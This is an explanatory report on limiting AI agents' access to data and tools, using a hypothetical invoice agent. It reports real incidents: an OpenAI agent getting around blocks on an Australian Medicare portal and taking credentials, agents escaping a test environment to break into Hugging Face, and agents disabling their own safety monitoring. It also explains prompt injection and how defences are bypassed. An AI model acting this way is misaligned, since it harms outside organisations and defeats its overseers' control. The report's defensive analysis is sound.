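# Governing AI agents' access to sensitive data and tools as their autonomy grows

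## What is an AI agent, and what makes its access explicit?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the model can call to read from or act on another system, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Governing an agent's access means deciding what it may read, change and spend, and enforcing that decision while the agent works.

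There is no generally agreed definition of "agent". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Software agents have existed for a long time, and many follow fixed rules. The recent kind runs on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. An agent with an email tool can send a letter to a supplier, whereas a chatbot only drafts the letter and a person decides whether to send it.

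### The invoice agent and its parts

A hypothetical wholesaler has a few hundred suppliers. An accounts clerk used to open each emailed invoice, find the supplier in the ledger (the record of what the company owes each supplier and which bank account to pay), and prepare the payment. An agent now does that job, and the finance manager is accountable for it.

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a bill for €1,840. The software around the model passes it the email text and its standing instructions. The model requests a search of the ledger for that supplier. Ordinary code runs the search and returns the result. The model then compares the bill with the order on file and requests a draft payment. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. If the bill had lacked an order number, the model might have searched older emails or asked the supplier for one.

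IMDA divides an agent of this kind into eight parts. The model interprets text and chooses the next action. Instructions in ordinary language define the agent's job and what it should avoid, such as "prepare payments only for invoices that match an order". Memory keeps information from earlier work, such as the fact that one supplier always bills in dollars. Planning is the model's trained ability to break a task into steps, and the tools (here a mailbox reader, a ledger search and a payment form) carry out those steps. Protocols are the standard formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and each other. Controls, such as access limits and human approvals, restrict the agent, and logs record what it did.

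Everything the model takes into account at one time has to fit in its context window, including the instructions, the emails and the ledger entries returned by the search. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, has a window of one million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word, so the window has room for many hundreds of invoices. It holds instructions and data together as text. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace part of the difficulty of controlling agents to this mixture, because the agent works out its next step from whatever text has come in. A stranger's email can contain a sentence that the agent follows as an instruction, an attack that security researchers call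 prompt injection.

An agent can also call other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026, describes systems that create their own sub-agents for parts of a job. The invoice agent might start one to read a ninety-page supply contract and report the agreed price. IMDA sees an advantage in this split because each agent can have a narrower set of tools and permissions. The contract reader, for example, doesn't need the payment form. But agents that work together pass text to one another, and that text can include confidential data that the receiving agent doesn't need.

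### What an agent can do, and how much it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people easily confuse when they call an agent powerful. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, as determined by its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent, rather than a person or a fixed procedure, decides what to do next. Either can be large while the other is small. IMDA illustrates the four combinations with a software engineering agent, and the invoice agent fits the same scheme.

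| Action-space | Autonomy | IMDA's software engineering agent | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write files or use the web | Sees senders and subject lines and asks the clerk before opening a message |
| Small | High | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Reads invoices and ledger entries in any order it likes and reports mismatches; cannot prepare payments |
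| Large | Low | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure | Reads mail, edits the ledger and sends payments, but the clerk confirms each step |
| Large | High | Browses, writes code, tests it and releases it independently | Reads, edits and pays according to its own plan |

Different controls limit an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Removing the payment form shrinks the action-space, whatever the model outputs. If the company instead requires the clerk's confirmation, the agent has less autonomy but still has access to the payment form, so safety depends on the clerk's attention. An agent with a small action-space can still do harm. The agent in the table's second row cannot change any figures, but it can read every price the company has negotiated.

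Some agents have no short list of tools to inspect. A computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can in principle do anything a person could do at that machine. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, filling in online forms and updating customer records this way. It reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An invoice agent with a browser could reach the ledger, and also the payroll site if the browser was logged in there.

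By late 2026, agents can work for days without a person. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. The best score in the same article on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows and is therefore closer to the invoice agent's job, is 53.9%.

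OpenAI's figures for its own research work are similarly mixed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that need substantial correction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

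Consistency matters as much as peak ability in a job like the invoice agent's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions from real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. A company can leave such an agent to work alone for a long time, but it cannot assume that every ledger entry will be right.

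### Permission, authority, grant and approval

An agent's abilities do not determine what it is allowed to do. Zhou and Zhang describe what it is allowed to do with four terms that people blur in everyday speech. A permission is a rule that allows one specific kind of access or operation, such as reading the accounts mailbox. Authority is everything a person or agent may read and do; the finance manager's authority covers salaries, contracts and the company's bank accounts. A grant gives part of that authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's confirmation of a particular action before it takes effect, such as the manager agreeing to one payment of €40,000.

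An agent can have access to a tool without having permission to use it in every way the tool allows. Suppose the finance manager permits payments up to €5,000 and writes the limit into the agent's instructions, but the payment form accepts any amount. The agent's action-space then includes payments above €5,000, which exceed its authority.

An agent can often reach the same goal by several routes, and Zhou and Zhang stress that permission for one route need not cover another. To check a supplier's bank details, the invoice agent could look in the ledger or upload the invoice to an online verification service. The upload would disclose the invoice to an outside firm, and permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to others. A correct payment would not show that the agent had stayed within its permissions.

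### Implicit and explicit access

Access is implicit when an agent inherits it or is assumed to need it, and nobody has specifically decided to grant it for the task. The easiest way to set up the invoice agent is to let it log in as the clerk. It can then access everything the clerk can, including years of correspondence, customer price lists, and perhaps a shared folder that the clerk never opens. Another common shortcut is to give the agent a key to the whole finance system in case it needs more access later.

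The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then use everything the agent can reach, including its power to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions. The agencies also give smaller examples that are more mundane and probably more common, such as a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

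An AI agent's access is explicit when a named person has granted it and specified the data, operations, purpose and duration. Systems must also refuse any access outside that grant.

To make the invoice agent's access explicit, the finance manager might let it read messages in the accounts mailbox and suppliers' names, bank details and open orders in the ledger. The agent could also draft payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already on file. The grant would be for settling invoices and would end on 31 March. The mailbox, the ledger and the bank's system would reject any other request from the agent. The borrowed login meets almost none of these conditions. The company gave it to the clerk for the clerk's whole job, it lasts as long as the clerk's employment, and the ledger cannot refuse the agent anything it would allow the clerk.

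IMDA recommends much the same. An agent's authority should be narrow, last for a set time or session and not be transferable, and organisations should record who delegated it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The six cyber agencies are more cautious. They advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would keep the invoice agent away from payments.

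The ideas behind the test date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of them matter most here. Least privilege means that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. Everything else is refused because of a related principle, that a system should start from no access and add permissions. If someone forgets to add a permission, users soon complain, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed.

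Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier permission check, because the authority may have changed since. The cyber agencies describe this fault in AI agents, saying that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up and not at each call.

Agents make both principles harder to apply. Least privilege depends on knowing what the task needs, but an agent may discover that it needs a document only after reading another one. If the finance manager draws the grant too tightly, the agent stalls at the first invoice without an order number, but if she leaves generous room for surprises, the grant becomes nearly as broad as the broad key. Checking every access depends on the checker being able to see every effect, and one call by an agent may set off further effects in other tools, agents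 and outside services. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems typically work with fixed scopes, while agents in complex settings need fine-grained permissions that change with the task and the risk.

### Three risks

Data exposure and system modification are among the harms that matter most in deciding how much access an agent should have. Data exposure means information reaches someone who should not have it. For example, the invoice agent might answer a supplier's question about a late payment and attach a statement that shows a competitor's prices. System modification means a damaging change to records, money or software, whether through an attack or a mistake. For example, the agent might overwrite a supplier's bank account number with one from a forged email.

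Error accumulation is slower, because each later step treats an earlier mistake as fact. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. The invoice agent could misread a supplier's dollar invoice as euros, save the wrong currency to its memory, and overpay that supplier every month, with each payment well under the €5,000 limit.

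## Why does more autonomy call for more explicit permission?

When the clerk confirms every step, her attention makes up for limits that nobody wrote down. She sees that the agent is about to open the salaries folder and stops it. An agent that works alone for a day has no such person beside it. The case for explicit permission rests on four premises:

1. The agent picks its own route, so a person who agrees to the goal has not examined the routes.
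2. An employee's judgement keeps broad access within bounds, and that judgement does not pass to the agent with the password.
3. Agents act faster than people can watch.
4. The larger the action-space, the more harm each failure can do.

If these hold, the company cannot rely on having agreed to the goal or on someone stepping in when the work goes wrong. It has to decide beforehand what the agent may read, change and spend, and its systems have to block everything else. *AI agents are collaborating and hacking external systems*, from the trade publication ICT&health, reaches the same conclusion for hospitals, arguing that they should decide in advance which actions an agent may take automatically and which need a person's consent.

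The premises about routes, judgement and watching matter more as autonomy grows. The premise about harm concerns the actions available to the agent. It applies even to an agent that asks before each step, because the person who answers can make mistakes too.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a non-public part of an Australian government website while looking for a statistic. The public record is unusually detailed because OpenAI published an account and the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

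OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement at length, reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. A health economist might have given an assistant the same task, and OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics.

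The figure was hard to find. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That site also blocked some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Cyprus Mail.

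Once inside, the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). It also read source code, still looking for the spending figure. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The portal holds no individual claims, bank details or patient histories, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age reported.

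Twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
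| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and inform the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the incident |

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited from August to September because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. Even after the month's delay, the email reported no evidence of access to credentials, whereas OpenAI's statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that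 Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. Australia has since decided to make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The incident is good evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a harmless goal after being refused. A person in its place would probably have written to the agency or reported that the figure was not available. But one incident is little help in estimating how often agents do this. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, but its review covered billions of runs, so such behaviour could still be very rare per run.

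A permission list in OpenAI's own files would not have protected Services Australia by itself. The company already expected the model to use published statistics, but that expectation did not block access to anything else. Either OpenAI's network had to keep the agent off the live web, or the portal had to refuse it access. OpenAI has now cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives the models saved copies of web pages instead. The Institute of Health and Welfare's access controls withstood the agents' attempts, but the older Medicare portal's did not.

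The agents also took configuration details and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system linked to the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the agents should have been able to access, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. Marles called the agents' dealings with that department and two other bodies "entirely normal".

### How well the premises hold

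The number of ways an agent can carry out a task grows quickly as it uses more tools and takes more steps. If the invoice agent has six tools and takes five steps, it can call them in 7,776 different sequences (6⁵), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The finance manager who tells it to settle an invoice has perhaps two or three of these sequences in mind. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled a stranger's booking, which he presumably had not pictured.

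This premise is nearly true by definition, since an agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy. But it doesn't establish much on its own, because employees also choose how to do their work, and few companies write down every step for a clerk.

Companies can leave those steps unwritten because they rely on a clerk's judgement when something unexpected comes up. She could open the salaries folder but probably doesn't, because she knows it is none of her business and she would have to explain herself if anyone noticed. An agent that logs in with her password has no job to lose. The habits it learned in training may be good, but the company knows much less about them than about those of a clerk it has employed for ten years.

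Experience with people is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MyJoyOnline reports that Hugging Face later told security professionals the agents had made strange decisions and mistakes that no human hacker would have made. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of their own agents accessing outside systems, so the problem isn't limited to one company's training.

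The argument requires only that the company has good reason to trust the clerk's discretion and does not yet have comparable reason to trust the agent's. This can be true even though agents have some judgement and some employees abuse their access.

**Speed.** Hugging Face also described agents trying thousands of methods at the same time, which no person could follow as it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The staff had time to act but misjudged what they were seeing. The volume of data makes oversight even harder. OpenAI's search through past runs covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day, and AI models do much of the reading.

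The premise is sound for human watchers but weaker for automated ones, because software can watch at machine speed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff to review it urgently. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it is not meant to, and that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports.

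Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for explicit limits. An alarm for unintended internet use works only if somebody has specified the intended use. It may also come too late to stop the first unauthorised action. A finance manager alerted within a minute can stop a second wrong payment, but the first may already have left the account.

An equally reliable agent can do more harm when it has more authority. Suppose the invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and gets one in a thousand badly wrong, or two a month (both rates are invented). If the agent can only read and report, each failure wastes some of the clerk's time. If it can make one payment of up to €5,000 per invoice, the two failures can lose at most €10,000. Without a cap, they could lose whatever is in the account.

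The Medicare incident fits this pattern. Its effects were small largely because the government kept the statistics apart from the systems that handle individual claims. The same persistence directed at a claims database could have exposed medical histories. Saxe, an expert, told Scientific American that models have become powerful enough for failures in testing to spill into real systems. But the damage Hugging Face had disclosed by then was limited to several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. So far, the public evidence for this premise is more about potential harm than large losses.

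However, taking tools away from an agent may prompt it to look for ways around the controls, as the Medicare agent began to do when it could not get what it needed. Limiting an agent's actions reduces harm only if other systems enforce the limits. It also helps to give the agent an acceptable way to finish without success, such as reporting that it could not find the supplier's order.

### Objections and replies

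#### "Better-behaved models will need fewer limits"

This objection challenges the premise about judgement. If a future model stopped at every refusal and asked whenever it was unsure, the company could trust it as it trusts the clerk. The Medicare agent is also weak evidence against finished products because it lacked some of their safeguards.

Progress has not been steady, however. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents ran on models already available to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* adds that the company had cancelled the launch of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal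 tests.

Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio expects misbehaving agents to become more common and more competent. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*, he argues that the priority should be to keep an agent that crosses a boundary away from sensitive material. His company has an interest in selling such protection, but his point about competence is fair, because a more capable agent can do more with the same access on the rare occasion when it goes wrong.

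Behaving well is also not enough for an agent to know what the company has decided. An honest temporary clerk on her first day still has to ask whether she may tell one supplier what another charges, because the answer depends on contracts and the owner's preferences.

Better models would therefore weaken the premise about judgement, but most of the argument would still hold. The manager still would not have examined the routes, and one failure with an uncapped payment form could still empty the account. A good record is a reason to widen a grant, for instance from €5,000 to €20,000 per payment, but not to stop deciding what the grant contains.

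#### "Nobody can specify open-ended work in advance"

People who raise this objection agree that agents choose how to do a task. But they argue that if nobody can foresee the steps an agent will take, nobody can list the permissions it will need. For example, an agent investigating a disputed invoice might need a delivery note, then a contract, and then three-year-old emails from an employee who has since left.

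A grant of permission can set boundaries and leave the agent free to choose its steps within them. The engineer who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build an operating system in an empty folder could not have named the files beforehand, but he could have confined the agent to that folder. For the skin-medicine task, "use only published sources, and report it if the figure isn't there" would have stated the limits well enough without predicting the agent's steps. Enforcing those limits would still have required the restrictions on network access that OpenAI introduced later.

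When the agent reaches the limit of its permissions, it can ask for more access. If the old emails seem worth a request, it can ask the finance manager to allow a search of one former employee's mailbox for one supplier's name. Such requests take time, so companies are tempted to set loose limits from the start.

The objection succeeds against very detailed permissions for exploratory work, where the company has to choose between wide boundaries and frequent interruptions. It is much weaker against limits on the worst outcomes. The company doesn't need to foresee how the agent will investigate an invoice to know that the agent should not change a supplier's bank details or pay out €500,000.

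#### "Written permissions go stale"

Suppose a company gives its agent access to a folder of contracts in January, and in March someone saves a spreadsheet of salaries there. The wording of the permission hasn't changed, but it now covers data that nobody meant to include. This raises doubt about whether a permission written in advance still matches what the company wants when the agent acts on it, though it doesn't challenge the four premises.

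Implicit access goes stale in the same way, but the problem is harder to notice. A borrowed login covers the new spreadsheet and anything else the clerk gains access to in later years, and it has no set review date. The finance manager's grant ends on 31 March, so she must renew it or let it lapse. She can also describe the data by kind, as "supplier contracts", although the folder can enforce that limit only if someone labels the files.

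The argument holds despite this objection only if companies regularly review and update their agents' permissions. A company can do this easily for one agent, but with hundreds of agents, some of which start sub-agents, permissions may change faster than anyone reviews them. Trusting a list of permissions that nobody has checked for a year could be worse than openly admitting that the agent can see everything.

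#### "Ordinary IT security already covers this"

Many security specialists see little new here. Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf told ITPro that "security fundamentals remain unchanged", and that companies should secure agents at least as tightly as any other identity, with strict permissions and continuous monitoring. The principle of least privilege is half a century old. Kwon described the Services Australia breach as not very sophisticated, and a more secure website would probably have withstood it. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly argues that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computer systems before writing new ones for AI.

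This is the strongest of the four objections, and it is correct about the principles. Its proponents can accept every premise and reply that the conclusion has been standard advice since 1975. They can add that a well-run company would have closed the salaries folder to its clerk rather than rely on her judgement.

But many companies are not run that way. They leave folders open and let logins build up extra permissions, and usually nothing bad happens, because the people who hold the logins don't go looking for what they can reach. Companies can't rely on that restraint with an agent that tries one route after another. As they give agents more autonomy, they have to follow old advice that they could previously get away with ignoring.

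Ordinary checks can also miss harm that comes from combining permitted actions. They typically establish who is asking and whether that account may perform the operation, and they take each request separately. The invoice agent may have permission to read every supplier's prices and to answer suppliers' emails. It could then send one supplier's prices to a competitor and pass both checks.

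## How can an agent expose data it was allowed to read?

The invoice agent has to read suppliers' prices to check their bills, but the company does not want a competitor to see those prices. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who receives the data and why, and a permission to read does not specify either.

Zhou and Zhang separate four decisions that are treated as one when an agent uses a borrowed login: whether the agent may read the source, whether it may share the data with another agent, whether it may send the data to a hosted service, and whether the data may leave the organisation.

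### One supplier record, from the ledger to an email

The ledger record for the packaging supplier that billed €1,840 for 4,000 boxes contains a bank account number, an agreed price of €0.46 a box, and a clerk's note that the owner is in hospital and would be grateful for early payment. The agent needs only the account number and the price to check the bill, but the ledger search returns the whole record, including the note.

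| Where the record goes | Who or what can now read it | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model, beside everything else in the task | Which fields does this task need? |
| Memory | The same agent in later tasks, including other suppliers' | What may the agent keep, and for how long? |
| Logs | Whoever maintains or audits the system | May the logs hold the content, or only a reference to it? |
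| Sub-agent | Another agent with its own tools | Which part of the record does its job require? |
| Hosted service | An outside firm | May this firm process these data? |
| Outgoing email | The recipient, and anyone the recipient forwards it to | May this recipient have this content? |

If the model runs on a provider's servers, a record reaches an outside firm as soon as it enters the context window. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that this can happen even when the agent's software runs on a company machine. Most companies will have approved their model provider, but they are less likely to have approved an online verification service that the agent finds halfway through a job.

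An agent can leak data through its logs and drafts, which people tend to overlook because they don't think of them as output. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) notes that leaks can arise whenever a system puts retrieved private content into the context, not only in the final answer. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) looks at the traces that edited documents leave, such as tracked changes and comments, and adds that a model's written reasoning can also contain what its answer withholds. The invoice agent might mention the hospital in a draft statement of account, delete the sentence, and send the file with its revision history attached.

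A clerk who approves every outgoing email therefore covers only the last row of the table. OpenAI likewise says that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approval limits what it sends but does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or close other permitted paths. Once the email has been sent, nobody can reliably get the information back.

### What a large context window changes

If a supplier record takes up 300 tokens, a file of 400 suppliers takes up 120,000, or 12% of the million-token context window of a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. When windows were small, developers had to select the records for each invoice. Now they can load the whole file and let the model find what it needs, which is less work and often gives better answers.

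The agent then has 400 records in its context, instead of one, alongside a stranger's email. If it follows an instruction in that email, it could expose all 400 without another search, so a limit on ledger searches would not help.

The agent can also combine records that the company used to keep apart. The ledger shows the purchase price of a box, €0.46, and the customer price list shows the selling price, say €0.70. An agent that can read both can calculate the margin, which is in neither document, and include it in a summary for someone who is not allowed to see either one.

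There is some evidence that agents find it harder to withhold sensitive information when they have more data to work through. *CI-Work* (2026) tests agents on office tasks in which the material they retrieve mixes essential and sensitive information. Leading models had to trade usefulness against privacy, and the trade-off got worse with the large, dense collections of data that real companies have.

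Sensitive data in an agent's context can leak even when the context window is small. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that placed a US social security number in an agent's context and tested two models at seven context sizes, from zero to 256,000 tokens. Neither model gave the number when asked directly, but prompt injection extracted it from both at least once at every size. A large window is a problem mainly because developers have less reason to leave sensitive data out.

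### Leaks without an attacker

Suppose a sales assistant at the packaging supplier writes to ask when the company will pay. The agent replies that the money will arrive on Friday, ahead of the due date, because the owner is in hospital. The sales assistant may not have known about the hospital stay, so the agent may have disclosed it even though nobody attacked the agent and every statement in the email is true.

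Researchers usually analyse such cases with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The owner told the clerk about the illness to explain a request. A list of secret items would not settle who else may hear of it, because the same sentence is appropriate in a message to the finance manager but not in one to the sales assistant.

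*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents share protected details that a task does not require them to pass on. It gave 12 agents 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, documents and calendars, and in each task the agent would come across such details. In one, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra also sent the hiring manager the candidate's background check.

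The best agent leaked protected details in 32.5% of tasks and the worst in 94.4%. Running each task five times raised leak rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that protects details in one run may leak them in the next.

These rates overstate the risk in everyday use because Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to create occasions for oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. But none of the instructions asked for the protected details, and real managers do ask for such briefings.

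How often the agents leaked data varied widely by the kind of data. On average, they leaked credit card information in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Because a card number looks secret wherever it appears, while the note about the owner's illness looks like a helpful explanation, a company should expect its agent to guard the account number much better than the note.

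A more capable agent does not reliably leak less data. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points among computer-use agents that were about equally good at completing tasks. A company that tests its invoice agent only on whether it pays bills correctly will learn almost nothing about what data the agent discloses.

An agent can also disclose information through its actions, without writing it down. *SPILLage* (2026) studies how shopping agents on Amazon and eBay can reveal facts about their users through clicks, scrolling and search filters. If the invoice agent looked for cheaper boxes on a trading site and set the maximum price to €0.45, the site's operator could guess what the company pays now.

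Instructions to be discreet protect data much better against some requests than others. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an elaborate written procedure that tells an agent to verify who is asking and to get the data owner's consent. The agent leaked only 1.9–3.0% of protected items when faced with the tricks the procedure was designed to stop, but 43.8–75.6% when the requests looked like ordinary shared work. The model did not treat those as requests for information, so it never started the procedure.

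### Prompt injection

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because models cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source. Willison, a software developer, named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

An attacker who wanted the wholesaler's prices could send a bill with an extra paragraph asking the agent to include other suppliers' terms in its reply. The attacker never logs in to the ledger, because the agent reads it using its own valid access. This makes the agent a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that web searches can also bring in hostile text, so blocking email from strangers would not be enough for an agent that also browses.

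Models have become much better at ignoring such text. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *The Same Zero* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 4.3% of 576 runs. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models now resist its injections without added defenses.

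But AgentDojo's attacks are published and fixed, while a real attacker can write new ones and keep trying. At a 4.3% success rate, twenty independent attempts would have a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.957²⁰). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research that bypassed a combination of two training-based defences in every attempt, and a dozen other defences with similar ease. This is why Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

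### Three conditions that together allow theft

An attacker who injects an instruction gains little unless the agent has data worth stealing and a way to send it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three because it can read the ledger, takes in email from the mailbox and replies to suppliers. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. The invoice agent could put it in the payment form's reference field, which suppliers read on their bank statements, and an agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen data into the address it requests.

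Removing any one condition breaks the chain. The costs are quite different.

| Condition removed | The invoice agent after the change | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Reads bills and answers suppliers, but cannot open the ledger | The agent cannot compare a bill with an order, which is most of the job |
| Untrusted content | Works only from bills that suppliers enter in a form with fixed fields and no free text | Suppliers have to change how they bill, and the clerk handles every dispute |
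| A way to send data out | Matches bills and drafts replies for the clerk to send; ordinary code fills in the payment reference | The clerk checks 200 drafts a month, if one in ten of 2,000 invoices needs a reply |

For this company, the option in the last row is probably the cheapest. Accepting email only from suppliers on file would be cheaper, but it wouldn't really remove untrusted content, because any of several hundred suppliers might want a competitor's prices, and an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

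Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule four months after Willison's post. An agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session, and one that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta also widened the condition about sending data out to include any change to a system, so the rule covers a payment to a fraudster as well as a stolen price list. An agent's combination of properties may change during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web and then lose its outside connection before it opens the ledger.

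A manager can apply this rule with a list of tools and no knowledge of how models work, so it is a good place to start. But the rule is coarse because it treats the packaging supplier's own order and a rival's prices alike as private data, so it cannot distinguish a proper reply from a leak. It also does not address mistakes like the hospital email, and Meta states that the rule is not sufficient against agent errors or excessive privileges.

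### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control is a finer-grained method that lets an agent keep all three properties while software outside the model controls which data go where. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to agents in a system called FIDES.

Each piece of data gets a label when a tool reads it. The label lists who may read the data and records whether the source is trusted. For the invoice agent, the label on the packaging supplier's order might list finance and that supplier as readers, and the label on a rival box maker's price might list finance and the rival. Both come from the ledger, which the company trusts. The supplier's email is untrusted because an outsider wrote it.

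The model's output then inherits labels from its inputs. Nobody can say for certain which inputs influenced a given sentence, so the system assumes that all of them did. Only people who may read every input may read the result, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For a result z produced from x and y:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before an email leaves, ordinary code compares its recipients with the label and sends it only if every recipient is among the readers.

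Suppose the packaging supplier asks whether its bill has arrived. The agent has read the supplier's email and the order on file. Both have the readers {finance, packaging supplier}, so their intersection is the same set. The agent's reply to the supplier confirms €1,840 for 4,000 boxes, and the check allows it because the supplier is in that set.

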